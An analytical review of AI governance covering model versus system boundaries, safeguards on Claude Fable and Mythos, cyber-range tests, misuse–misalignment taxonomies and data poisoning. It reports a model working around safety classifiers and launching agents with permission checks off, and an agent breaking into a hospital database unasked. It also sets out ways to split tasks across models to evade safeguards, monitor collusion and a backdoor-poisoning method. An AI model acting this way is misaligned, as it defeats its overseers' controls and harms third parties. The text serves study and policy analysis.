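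The OECD simplified this scheme in 2022. Its new diagram put the AI model where the operational logic had been, although the text still described the model as a representation. By 2024 the OECD also described a model as a core component that makes inferences from inputs to produce outputs. It counted programs as models even if they chose actions directly, without representing their surroundings. The term "model" now covered the decision to brake, which in 2019 had belonged to the rest of the system.

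The change was made because a language model produces answers itself and doesn't just inform another component. The OECD also stated that its definition of a system deliberately does not address liability. But the EU uses "model" and "system" to assign different duties to different companies, and Sun and colleagues argue that the OECD's wording is too loose for that purpose.

For today's neural networks, they propose keeping "model" for the trained parameters and their architecture. Everything around them, including the interface and the configuration that connects the parts, belongs only to the system, which can contain several models. A part therefore belongs to a model if it is a component of the system and consists of trained parameters. This settles most of the hard cases:

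| Part | Trained parameters? | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt (standing instructions that the operator gives the model) | No | System |
| Retrieval database (documents that the system looks up while answering) | No | System |
| Fine-tuning adapter (a small set of extra weights attached to the original ones) | Yes | Model |
| Output filter that follows fixed rules | No | System |
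| Output filter trained to recognise harmful text | Yes | Disputable |

Sun and colleagues are not quite consistent about the trained filter. They say that it can count as part of a model, but elsewhere they class filters as system components. The inconsistency can be resolved with another of their rules, under which trained parts form one model if they work together on a single inference and cannot perform it separately. A filter can usually work without the model it guards, so it seems best to treat it as a second model in the same system.

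These definitions are easy to apply because they classify a part by what it consists of, but they reveal little about how much the part matters. For example, connecting a chatbot to a company's servers can make it far more dangerous without changing the model, while an adapter that only makes the chatbot more polite does change the model. Sun and colleagues don't claim to settle when a change is large enough to create new duties. They say lawmakers should revise or abandon the boundary if it stops matching real differences in control or responsibility.

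### Whether safety belongs to the model

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without knowing where and how people will use it. Their main example is phishing, in which an attacker emails a victim a malicious link or attachment. The email itself can be ordinary, such as a note that mentions a project deadline and asks the victim to open a file. Because the harm is in the file, which the attacker doesn't need to show the model, the only way to make a model refuse to write phishing emails is to make it refuse to write any emails.

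They make similar arguments about biology and disinformation. Most questions a would-be bioterrorist would ask are about ordinary laboratory work. A propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of true news stories and add misleading context afterwards. In each case the attacker makes an acceptable request and gets an acceptable answer, so training the model to resist jailbreaks wouldn't help.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse should be outside the model, at the places where attackers use its output. For phishing, these are email scanners and lists of malicious websites. They also consider monitoring by the model's host promising. An analyst reviewing hundreds of requests from one account has much more evidence than a model that has to judge each request as it arrives.

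They make exceptions for memorised copyrighted text and for content that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as sexual images of children. They originally included non-consensual intimate images, but withdrew the example after a reader pointed out that a model has no information about whether the person shown has consented. They still think it reasonable for a developer to block all nude images. This suggests that a blanket refusal can be sensible even when the model lacks context, as long as it blocks little of value, whereas refusing all emails would block too much.

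The argument is mainly about misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor think it applies less strongly to other failures, such as accidents, bias and reward hacking (when a model finds an unintended way to score well on its task).

In May 2024, O'Keefe replied in his newsletter, *Jural Networks*, that safety is sometimes a model property, because intervening on the model itself sometimes makes sense. He argued that other interventions belong in the system or the place of use, and he objected to blanket statements that exclude either kind. Narayanan and Kapoor see some use in model training, and O'Keefe doesn't consider it sufficient, so they disagree mainly about how often the model is a good place to intervene.

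The model is more often a good place to prevent misuse when it acts as an agent. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves describe an automated attack that developers should watch for, in which AI scans social media profiles, writes a phishing email, takes over an account, copies out the data and hides the traces. If one model carries out the whole sequence, it has most of the context that a model asked only to write the email would lack. Refusing would block very little legitimate work, apart from that of security firms hired to attack their clients' networks.

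A model can't easily tell whether a user works for such a firm. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 did. This supports O'Keefe, because it shows that models differ in how readily they accept such claims. But even a very cautious model can't verify them, so somebody outside it has to check who the customer is.

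An attacker can also remove the context by dividing up the work. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a blog post on the same release, reports that testers from Trajectory Labs sent 6,500 requests to Claude Fable 5.1 over 74 hours and never got a working exploit from it alone. They obtained four exploits, each by using a second, weaker model as well. A model that does a whole task may be a good judge of what the task is for, which gives attackers a reason to split the task between models.

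### Claude Fable and Claude Mythos

Since June 2026, Anthropic has offered the same weights under two names. Claude Fable is available to everyone, and Claude Mythos is for organisations that Anthropic has vetted. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), explains that Fable's safeguards pass queries on some topics to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic found that Fable 5 scored about as well as Mythos 5 where the safeguards didn't trigger and about as well as Opus 4.8 where they did. In November, the company released the current pair, version 5.2, which *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again describes as one underlying model.

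In Sun and colleagues' terms, Fable is a system with several models in it. The main model answers most requests, classifiers look for dangerous ones, and an older model answers those that the classifiers flag. The published scores show some of what this arrangement changes:

| Test | Version | Mythos | Fable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (technical tasks) | 5.1 | 60.9% | 55.8% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 (scientific research) | 5.2 | 75.3% | 74.6% |
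| CyScenarioBench (hacking) | 5.2 | 76.3% | Not given |
| CVE Rediscovery (finding known software flaws) | 5.2 | 89.6% | Not given |
| Protein design | 5.2 | 85.1% | Not given |

Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks in fields such as physics simulation and formal proof, and paddo points out that none of them involves hacking. Anthropic nevertheless attributed Fable's score, which was 5.1 points lower, to tasks on which its cyber safeguards had intervened. Each score has a standard error of about two points. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 2.8 points, so chance could account for part of the gap. Anthropic's explanation is better evidence that the safeguards lowered the score than the size of the gap is. Anthropic ran the test with an earlier, less precise version of the safeguards, so the gap for the released product was probably smaller.

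On the scientific test, the safeguards made almost no difference to version 5.2. The two tests contain different tasks, so this result doesn't prove that Anthropic has improved the safeguards.

The two versions should differ most in hacking and biology, but Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, gives only Mythos scores for those fields. These scores describe what the weights can do. In most Claude applications, the safeguards send flagged cyber requests to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5, so the help the public gets in these fields depends on those models and on how many dangerous requests the classifiers miss.

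The safeguards can also introduce weaknesses. In a prompt injection attack, somebody hides instructions in a file or web page that an agent will read. paddo quotes Anthropic's results for Fable 5.1 against one strong attacker. The safeguards passed 64% of the requests to a fallback model. None of the 2,826 responses from Fable's own model gave the attacker what it wanted, but some of the fallback responses did. In a separate test of agents that operate a computer, 21 of the 29 successful attacks were against a fallback. paddo concludes that the safety mechanism is the weakest part of the product.

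These numbers don't quite establish that, because the classifiers decided which requests each model received and sent the suspicious ones to the fallback. Fable's own model may therefore have faced easier attacks. A fair comparison would give both models the same requests. Another Anthropic finding is more informative because it compares the whole Fable system with Mythos. Fable 5.1 with its fallbacks measured slightly less aligned than Mythos 5.1, because the older fallback models answered some requests that Mythos would have refused. The safeguards thus replace a more capable model with a less capable one that is sometimes more likely to comply. That is probably still a good tradeoff for a request to build a cyberweapon.

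Smaller changes to a system can also affect how a model behaves. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on claude.ai, its consumer website, the safety instructions in the system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests. A business that builds a product on the model with its own prompt may not get that benefit. Performance also depends on how much computation the model uses. With more computation for reasoning and no change to its weights, DeepSeek-V4-Flash came close to a much larger model in the same family on reasoning tasks. Anthropic generally reports scores at the highest effort setting, so a customer who chooses a lower one may see weaker results from the same weights.

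Mythos 5.1 is also used in a third product, Claude Security, which scans a company's code for flaws and suggests repairs for a person to review. Any Claude Enterprise customer can use it. These customers get the model's findings but, as paddo notes, can't prompt the model themselves. Anthropic has therefore made one dangerous ability widely available by limiting what customers can ask for, without vetting each customer as it does for Mythos.

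### The UK tests with safeguards off

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, instead removed the safeguards. It published the results on December 1, 2026, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. The two OpenAI models took over a simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. The institute had hardened the network and had not planted any way in, so the models had to do original security research. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded.

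The conditions also favoured the attacker because nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The result is still strong evidence about what the weights can do. It matters most for people who could run the models without the public safeguards, such as OpenAI's own staff or a thief who had copied the weights. It is also a warning about open models, which have recently matched the scores of public closed models within about six months. The institute says the result supports OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber risk, and that is a reasonable use of such a test.

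The result does not mean that any ChatGPT subscriber can take over a company for $168, because a subscriber would have to get a long series of suspicious requests past the safeguards before OpenAI noticed and closed the account. FAR.AI estimates that a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, if one exists, would cost more than $14,000. If the safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra are equally good, defeating them would cost over 80 times as much as the attack itself. But an attacker could reuse the jailbreak on many networks, so the cost per victim might be small.

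The obvious next experiment is to run the same models on the same network with the public safeguards on, and to report the success rate and cost with and without them. A further run could keep the model and product the same but add security staff who respond to the attack, which might make the danger much lower.

### Upstream and downstream safety

Engineers who work on aircraft or medical equipment are used to assessing a product together with its surroundings. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls this downstream safety. Engineers start from a hazard, such as a syringe pump that delivers the wrong dose, and work back to the faults that could cause it. They then design the product so that no single fault can cause the hazard. They set out the argument and evidence for the product's safety in a safety case, which covers a specific use in a defined environment.

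The same humanoid robot needs a different safety case in a care home than in a factory. In a care home, it may have to touch frail people who move unpredictably, so engineers would limit the force it can use. In a factory, the people most at risk are probably maintenance workers, and the most important protection may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they approach.

McDermid and colleagues call the safety work of general-purpose model developers "upstream safety". These developers test for dangerous capabilities, attack their own models, retrain them and add filters, mostly without a particular use in mind. The three researchers, at the University of York, come from the downstream tradition, but they think the two approaches could inform each other. For example, a developer might find that its model does badly when conditions differ from its training data. A company that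 builds self-driving cars with the model could then ask whether French and German road signs differ enough to cause a crash.

Experience with cars suggests that assessing a component in isolation is difficult. Some standards allow it. One of the researchers advised on an electric motor that manufacturers could fit to every wheel or only at the rear, and covering every possible arrangement was more complicated than analysing one actual design. A general-purpose model has far more possible uses than a motor.

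Downstream safety also leaves a gap. A maritime regulator can assess an AI system that plans voyages, but it lacks the legal power and the capacity to assess the general-purpose model inside. No industry's regulator naturally covers someone who asks a chatbot about pathogens. McDermid and colleagues compare the theft of a model's weights to what aviation engineers call a particular risk, such as an engine that bursts and cuts the power, fuel and hydraulic lines. The comparison fits because a theft would bypass the filters, customer checks and monitoring all at once.

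They also warn about common mode failures, in which several protections fail in the same way at the same time. Two models trained on the same data may well have the same blind spots. If two filters each stop 90% of attacks, 1% of attacks get past both when the filters fail independently, but 10% do when they miss exactly the same attacks. Fable's safeguards and fallback models all come from one company, so it would be useful to know how often one trick defeats several of them, which a list of safeguards doesn't show.

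For regulation, McDermid and colleagues sketch a safety case made of linked modules. The developer would argue that the general-purpose model is safe, and the company that deploys it would argue that the whole system is safe in its setting. This keeps the boundary between model and system but requires the two arguments to connect.

### Regulating the company instead

A rule for models or systems needs something that stays the same long enough to assess, and Ball (2025) argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that models no longer do. Developers change the weights almost weekly, sometimes without announcing it. Reasoning training produced frontier models that many existing thresholds would have missed. Future models may learn continuously, which would leave no final version to test.

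Ball would instead regulate the companies at the frontier. Oversight would cover all of a company's models, including those it uses only internally, along with its research practices and security. There are few frontier companies, so a regulator could get to know them. In his own version, a company could choose to submit to a private body that the government authorises and oversees. In return, it would be protected from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models.

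Anthropic's experience supports part of this argument. The company loosened Fable 5's biology safeguards after release to reduce false alarms. An assessment of the weights would not have covered that change, and an assessment of the product at release would have become out of date. A rule for the company could require it to test every significant change to the weights or the safeguards. It could also cover internal use, where there may be no product. While monitoring its own use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers, and very rare ones in which it launched other agents with permission checks disabled. These made up less than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored.

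The first objection is that lawmakers would still have to decide which companies the rules cover. If they used the compute of a company's largest model, they would bring back the compute threshold and all its problems. If they used revenue or spending, as the federal bill does for its upper tiers, the rules could miss a small company with a dangerous model.

A rule that applies to whole companies can also cover too much. Ball wants a rule that could cover every model a company develops, so a frontier company's translation tool might need paperwork that a smaller rival's identical tool does not. Regulators could avoid this by basing the duties on each model's danger, but they would then need to assess models again.

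Other dangers come from outside the frontier companies. A utility that connects a chatbot to the controls of a power station isn't a frontier developer, and neither is someone who downloads an open model and removes its safeguards. Ball accepts that monitoring is often infeasible for open models and says it is unclear how to solve this problem.

The protection from lawsuits is more contentious. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers should, morally, bear some of the costs of harmful use, since they profit from beneficial use. Under Ball's proposal, a company that met the private body's standards would be less exposed to lawsuits if customers misused its model. Whether the public would be safer depends on how strict those standards were. Ball includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, a serious risk when several private bodies compete for the same few AI companies.

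Regulating companies makes most sense as an addition to the other two approaches. A regulator that knows a company well can check how it tests, guards and updates its models, but somebody still has to check the hospital or power station that uses them.

### What moves with the weights

A thief who copied the Mythos weights to another computer would get the model's abilities, including whatever produced its scores on hacking and protein design. He would also get its trained behaviors, such as refusing some requests, which would remain until he retrained it. He would not get Anthropic's classifiers, fallback models, system prompts, customer checks or monitoring. He would have to supply his own tools and computing power, and the harm he could do would depend partly on how well his targets defended themselves.

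Capability tests and protection against theft therefore concern the weights, and the developer is the obvious party to be responsible for them. Filters, tools and access are part of the system, so whoever runs the system should be responsible for those. For Fable that is also Anthropic, but for an open model it could be anyone.

The risk can't be divided into fixed shares for the model and the system around it, because the value of a safeguard depends on what the model can do. If a model succeeds in 80% of the attacks it attempts, and a filter lets only 5% of malicious requests through, the filter cuts the success rate from 80% to 4%. For a model that succeeds 1% of the time, the same filter cuts the rate to 0.05%, which hardly matters. Improving the weights therefore changes how much the system needs to protect against, even if the system stays the same. Regulators would need new comparisons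 for each major model, and they currently depend largely on developers to publish them.

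## Arguments about misuse and misalignment

Misuse and misalignment differ in who, if anyone, intended the harm. Two break-ins can therefore belong to different classes even if they leave identical traces on a victim's servers. Neither an operation count nor a capability test can measure intent, so the debate about this boundary is mostly conceptual. It concerns whether the two classes are distinct and whether sorting harms this way helps prevent them.

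### From two classes to four

By 2019, people working on AI policy commonly divided the risks of AI into misuse and accidents. Making a fake video with AI to disrupt an election is misuse, and a self-driving car crashing because it misread the road is an accident. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that this division focuses on the last step in the causal chain that leads to harm. They wanted analysts to add a structural perspective by considering how a technology changes people's incentives and how incentives shape the technology.

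One of their examples is the 2018 crash in which an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but that engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering closing the unit. Better engineering might have helped, but the pressure to take risks would have remained.

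Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguish structural risks from misuse and accidents by asking what would have happened if one person had behaved differently. Deterring a criminal or training an engineer can prevent many cases of misuse and many accidents, but where the causes are structural, changing one person's behaviour leaves the risk about the same. They compare structural risks to an avalanche, where asking why the slope was so steep may be more useful than asking what set off the snow.

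They offered structure as a way of looking at any risk, including accidents and misuse. Later writers made it a third class, a division that Schuett called conventional in 2023. Under the original proposal, the Uber crash can be an accident with structural causes, but a scheme of three separate classes requires classifying it as either an accident or a structural risk.

Google DeepMind's researchers use four classes in their plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, define them as follows:

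| Class | What happens | Main source of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user instructs the AI to cause harm, against the developer's intent | A hostile user |
| Misalignment | The AI knowingly causes harm, against the developer's intent | A hostile AI |
| Mistakes | The AI causes harm without knowing that it will | A complicated world |
| Structural risks | Many people, organisations or AI systems interact harmfully, and changing any one of them would not have prevented it | Incentives and culture |

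This scheme splits the old class of accidents by whether the AI "knew" it was causing harm. Shah and colleagues use "knew" very broadly, to cover a bias the model picked up in training and even a learned belief that a harmful action is good.

Shah and colleagues chose the classes because each needs different defences. To defend against a hostile user, a developer tests what the model can do, trains it to refuse, vets customers, monitors requests and protects the weights from theft. To defend against a hostile AI, the developer first tries to train the model to have the intended aims, using other AI systems to help people judge its work. In case that fails, the developer also limits the model's access and monitors it constantly, as it would an employee it didn't trust. Shah and colleagues leave mistakes and structural risks out of their plan because they think ordinary safety engineering can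 handle most mistakes, while structural risks often require new norms or institutions.

Shah and colleagues also say that the classes overlap and don't cover everything. For example, a misaligned AI might recruit a criminal to help it copy its own weights out of the company. They would mostly respond to this by combining the defences from both classes. That works for a company choosing defences, but not for a court or an insurer that has to decide who pays.

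The definitions have a less obvious gap, because both misuse and misalignment depend on the developer's intent. If a company deliberately uses its own model to sabotage a rival, no user has defied the developer and the AI has done what the developer wanted, so the sabotage counts as neither. The omission is understandable in a developer's plan for its own work, but a law that copied the definitions would not cover deliberate harm by the people with the most access to the strongest models.

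Other schemes draw much the same line for a different reason. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter (Grey and Segerie, 2025), sorts risks by who or what bears primary responsibility. In simple cases, sorting by intention, defence or responsibility gives the same result. If a thief has a chatbot write a phishing campaign, he intended the harm, blocking him would have prevented it, and he is responsible for it. Critics of the boundary focus on cases where the three criteria give different results.

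### People who accept harm without wanting it

In *Misalignment and misuse* (2020), Grace attacks the idea that a bad outcome reflects one party's values. She starts from definitions in which people wanted the outcome in cases of misuse and the AI wanted it in cases of misalignment. Her argument then has two premises:

1. AI can give some people what they want at the expense of others they don't care about, such as future generations.
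2. When those people accept, the outcome depends both on their choice and on the AI's aims.

Such outcomes therefore belong to neither class alone. In Grace's example, Bob can buy an AI system that plans business strategy and will make his struggling company thrive. He suspects that if everyone buys such systems, the systems will control everything within a few hundred years, but he buys one anyway, much as businesses keep buying petrol vehicles despite climate change. Eventually the systems devote all the resources in the universe to keeping a set of 21st-century businesses nominally successful. The AI systems' strange values determine the outcome, but only because people like Bob knowingly chose them.

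The example depends on a broad definition of misuse. Bob accepted an AI takeover as a side effect but never asked for one, so under DeepMind's definition he isn't misusing anything. DeepMind's fourth class also fits him fairly well, since his refusal alone would have changed almost nothing. But putting him there attributes his decision to "incentives and culture", although he knew what he was doing. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) avoids having to choose one category by treating the degree of misalignment and the severity of misuse as separate variables, so an analyst can score Bob's case on each.

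Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, similarly objects to the older pair of terms. ("X-risk" means existential risk, which includes human extinction.) He thinks "accident" suggests that nobody could have foreseen the harm, while "misuse" suggests that a malicious person intended it. He expects most of the existential risk from AI to come from people who fit neither description because they see a danger and accept some risk in return for a large personal benefit. Competition makes this more likely. If he is right, the two terms leave out the main danger, and calling a disaster an accident excuses the people who took the risk.

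Several replies disputed what the words "accident" and "structural" suggest about blame. Rohin Shah, later the first author of DeepMind's plan, pointed out that people blame Boeing for the 737 MAX accidents, and said "structural" sounded to him more like a claim that nobody was at fault. Krueger called this a good point. Steven Byrnes added that the official inquiry into the Three Mile Island nuclear accident had "accident" in its name and still assigned plenty of blame. But Olivier Coutu reported that road safety specialists are giving up the word "accident" because it sounds like an excuse. Better vocabulary could settle this part of the dispute.

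The more substantial replies defended the distinction itself. Byrnes wants to distinguish an AI that kills everyone against the wishes of the people who switched it on from one that kills everyone because they wanted it to. In his experience, newcomers assume he means the second case even after he has repeatedly told them he means the first. Another commenter, zeshen, compared AI with guns. Safety procedures can stop an actor from mistaking a real gun for a prop, while preventing school shootings takes laws and security, and preventing wars takes diplomacy. Krueger replied that AI is very unlike guns.

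Rob Bensinger suggested a rule for cases that mix misuse and misalignment. If someone tries to become a dictator using an AI he can't control, the disaster counts as an accident, because his wishes don't affect what the AI does. This rule is sensible for a researcher studying how the AI failed, but it would be a poor one for a prosecutor, since the man did try to become a dictator.

Byrnes eventually agreed that accident and misuse are a bad dichotomy for existential risk. For example, two countries' military AI systems could wipe out humanity in the crossfire while each did what its own side wanted. He still saw a fairly solid line between what designers intended and what they never wanted. Krueger doubted even that line, because people's intentions rarely specify everything that matters.

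The replies show that it's useful to know whether anybody wanted the harm. But a narrower version of Krueger's objection still holds, because a choice between "wanted" and "not wanted" leaves out recklessness. American criminal law often uses a finer scale, which distinguishes harm caused purposely, knowingly, recklessly and negligently. Bob and the developers Krueger worries about mostly belong in the middle of that scale. An incident report could record a person's state of mind separately from whether the AI followed its instructions.

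### Coalitions of people and AI

Ngo (2024), in *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk based on research he did at OpenAI, proposed dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment. He argued roughly as follows:

1. As AI systems become agents, misusing one will mean telling it to go off and do something harmful on its own.
2. After that instruction, its behaviour will look much like that of an agent that decided to cause harm unprompted.
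3. Technical work against misuse and misalignment overlaps heavily.
4. For governance, the kind of actor matters more than whether a human or an AI is in charge.

Ngo would replace the categories of misuse and misalignment with the "misaligned coalition", a group of humans and AIs trying to seize power illegitimately, such as a terrorist group or a lawbreaking company. He thinks outsiders usually wouldn't need to know who is in charge of the coalition.

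He supports the fourth premise with the example of biological weapons. If terrorists are the main worry, restricting open models seems wise. But he thinks states probably build most of the worst weapons, and they will have advanced AI whether or not anyone releases the weights. In that case, open models might do more good by helping defenders. The example is persuasive. A coalition can also include a malicious developer, a case that DeepMind's definitions leave out.

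The third premise needs more testing, starting with Ngo's comparison between monitoring users and monitoring models. Both require a company to record what happens, flag suspicious activity and pass difficult cases to a better reviewer. Security specialists already monitor staff in a similar way. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) compares a misaligned model to an employee who pursues goals the organisation didn't intend, and DeepMind's plan draws on the same security practices.

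The two cases differ once the monitor finds something. A company can close a malicious customer's account and keep serving everybody else. If the model is misaligned, the company may have to restrict or withdraw the product, because every customer uses the same weights. The monitor is also less trustworthy when the model is the problem. Companies increasingly use AI to monitor AI, and Shah and colleagues warn that a misaligned monitor might deliberately fail to report a misaligned model. A hostile customer would have to trick the monitor to get the same help. Shah and colleagues also warn against using the monitor's findings in training, because the model might learn to hide bad behaviour.

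Ngo's second comparison is between planted backdoors and hidden aims. A backdoor is a behaviour that somebody trains into a model and that appears only in response to a trigger, such as a particular phrase. A model with hidden aims would behave well until it had a good opportunity to act on them. In both cases, testers have to find the inputs that make the model behave completely differently.

But they would search in different places. A backdoor's author can choose any trigger, including a common first name. A model with hidden aims would presumably respond to signs that nobody was watching or that it had gained more power, so testers could vary those signs. A backdoor also has an author, whom investigators might trace through the training data or the records of who had access to it. The two problems are most alike in what *AI Integrity* (2026) calls secret loyalties, which are hidden aims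 that an attacker trains into a model so that it covertly serves somebody's interests.

Ngo also compares hidden messages between AI systems with jailbreaks, because both are inputs that make a model do something bad. Training the receiving model to resist such inputs could help with both. Catching the sender differs between the two cases, because a person usually finds a jailbreak by sending many suspicious prompts, while two copies of one model might already share a code.

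Defences against misuse and misalignment overlap heavily in the safeguards around the model. DeepMind tests its defences against misalignment with a method adapted from misuse testing, in which a team prompts or retrains the model to attempt harm and checks whether the safeguards stop it. The overlap is much smaller in training, because a developer trying to prevent misuse wants the model to disobey some users, while one trying to prevent misalignment wants it to reliably do what people intend.

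The idea of a coalition also leaves out harms unrelated to seizing power. An agent that breaks into a database to finish a spreadsheet, for example, isn't part of a plot. Victims also need to know who was in charge, because they can sue a person or a company but not an AI.

### When obedience raises the risk of misuse

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) examine the tension between obeying and refusing in *Misalignment or misuse?* They argue that a misaligned AGI might take power from humanity, because power is useful for almost any goal. An AGI that reliably obeyed its operators would avoid that danger, but would give them enormous power over everybody else. A technique that makes AI more obedient could therefore reduce the risk of an AI takeover while increasing the risk of misuse.

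Training an AI to follow instructions more reliably can also make it more useful to criminals. Suppose a criminal's plan has 20 steps and fails if the AI departs from his instructions at any of them. If the AI follows each step with a probability of 90%, independently of the others, it completes the plan 12% of the time (0.9^20). If better training raises the probability to 99%, it completes the plan 82% of the time. For an honest user with a 20-step task, the same training would be a great improvement, because the AI would depart from its instructions in 18% of runs instead of 88%.

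Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think this dilemma is avoidable. The result depends partly on whose goals the AI adopts. An AI that gave weight to everyone it could affect would be much less useful to a tyrant than one that served only its owner. Alignment also comes in degrees, so an AI might be aligned enough not to seize power but too unreliable to carry out an elaborate crime. But a partly aligned AI could also carry out one catastrophic order and still be dangerous when no one is misusing it.

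They also distinguish static from dynamic alignment. A statically aligned AI has goals that match its operators' current goals, while a dynamically aligned AI's goals keep matching as the operators change their minds. Dynamic alignment protects better against a takeover, but it also makes an AI more useful for long, adaptable criminal plans.

The tradeoff differs between techniques. Companies commonly train models on feedback from people or other models to be helpful, honest and harmless. Helpfulness and honesty make a model more useful to a malicious user, and harmlessness training counteracts this only while its effects last. OpenAI's researchers removed nearly all of gpt-oss's refusals with little effect on its general abilities, leaving a model that would still follow instructions, including harmful ones. Representation engineering changes patterns inside a model to make it more honest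 or less inclined to seek power, but a person with access to the model's internals can use it to do the opposite. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung see less of a tradeoff in robustness research, which aims to keep a model's behaviour stable when it receives unusual or hostile inputs.

Their argument, which they call speculative, concerns AI that doesn't exist yet. It also depends on what counts as alignment. *alignment is not all you need* suggests that alignment might help against misuse if the most capable models refuse harmful requests and nobody can remove the refusals. Both claims can be true, because alignment in the sense of obedience helps a malicious operator, while alignment in the sense of durable refusal stops one. No developer has yet made refusals durable in an open-weight model.

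If the tradeoff is real, it is a good reason to keep misuse and misalignment separate. A developer that reported only one overall safety score could make its model more obedient, announce an improvement and fail to notice that the model had become more useful to people who want to misuse it. Regulators need the distinction most when they judge changes to how a model is trained. They don't need it for every measure, since Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect less racing between developers, outside assessments before release and clear liability to reduce both risks.

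### One intrusion in four versions

A hypothetical break-in shows how much the labels "misuse" and "misalignment" depend on what happened beforehand. A developer trains a model, and a software supplier fine-tunes it and builds a research agent on it. A market research firm buys the agent. The agent then guesses an administrator's password at a hospital, copies 40,000 patient records and saves them on the firm's server. The case has four versions, which differ in the events before the break-in but have the same hospital logs.

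In the first version, an employee of the firm tells the agent to break in and take the records. This is plain misuse. The agent could have refused, or the supplier could have noticed the request and suspended the account. The employee is the obvious person to hold liable, probably along with the firm. The developer and supplier might share some liability if they were careless about safeguards.

In the second version, the employee knows that the agent has ignored access restrictions before. He asks it for the most complete patient data it can get by morning and says he doesn't care how. Under DeepMind's definitions, the break-in looks like misalignment, because he didn't order it and the agent knowingly did something its developer didn't intend. But the employee was reckless, and calling the event misalignment would make him look like a bystander. His case is like Bob's, but on a much shorter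 timescale. If the agent had needed permission to use a password, he would have had to decide whether to allow it.

In the third version, the employee asks for a summary of published hospital statistics. One figure is missing, and the agent breaks in to find it. This is misalignment if the agent knew it had no permission. If it mistook the login page for a public one, DeepMind would call the break-in a mistake, and investigators might not be able to tell from the logs which it was. More of the responsibility now falls on the developer and the supplier, although the firm may have been negligent in giving the agent free access to the internet.

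In the fourth version, the employee makes the same innocent request but mentions a project by name. Months earlier, someone had slipped examples into the supplier's fine-tuning data that taught the model to steal records whenever that name appeared. The case resembles misuse because a person intended the harm, but it also resembles misalignment because neither the user nor the developer did.

| Version | Most natural label | Defence aimed at the cause | Party most clearly liable |
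|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered | Misuse | Refusals, account monitoring | The employee and the firm |
| Loosely ordered | Disputed; recklessness | Permission requests, supervision by the firm | The firm, perhaps with the supplier |
| Unordered | Misalignment, or a mistake | Better training, monitoring of the agent | The developer or the supplier |
| Caused by poisoned data | Disputed | Checks on training data and on the finished model | The poisoner, then whoever failed to check |

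Ngo is right that some defences would work in every version. A stronger password at the hospital would have stopped all four, and so would restricting the agent to a list of approved websites. But who should control that list depends on the version. The firm could manage it in the last three, but in the first the employee could add the hospital's website, so the supplier would have to control it. This supports DeepMind's reason for the boundary, because a safeguard does little if the person it is meant to stop controls it.

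Training the agent to follow instructions more exactly would probably prevent the third version. It would not prevent the first, and would make the agent more reliable at carrying out the break-in.

### Poisoned training data

Published schemes disagree about the fourth version. *The Shadow Self* (2026) counts bad values that come from training as misuse, and reserves "misalignment" for behaviour that arises from the agent's own preferences or objectives. DeepMind's definition of misuse requires that a user instruct the AI to do harm. The employee gave no such instruction, so the event better fits its broad definition of misalignment. *AI Integrity* would call it subversion of the model. Grey and Segerie come closest to describing the whole sequence when they note that misuse can enable misalignment by corrupting training.

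Checking the data is difficult because poisoned examples with almost no effect on their own can create a backdoor once somebody adds clean ones, as Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning*. They told a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German, and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in response to prompts containing the name Michael. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy of the model trained only on these lists never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, the resulting model answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

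Extra training didn't explain the result. Without clean data, even twenty times as many poisoned examples produced German answers at most 4% of the time. Clarke and colleagues suggest that the model needs a contrast. In the poisoned examples, the name and the number task always appear together, so training links the German habit mainly to the task. The clean examples contain the task without the habit, which leaves the name as the better explanation. They express this in a formula for the share of the habit that the model picks up:

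share = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q × n))

Here p is the number of poisoned examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to link the habit to the task and to the name, respectively. If a = 50 and c = 1,500 (illustrative values), then 5,000 poisoned examples alone give a share of 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 76%, while adding unrelated ones leaves it at 3%. The formula is only a rough account, and it can't explain why a second model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned the habit from 50,000 poisoned examples with no clean data.

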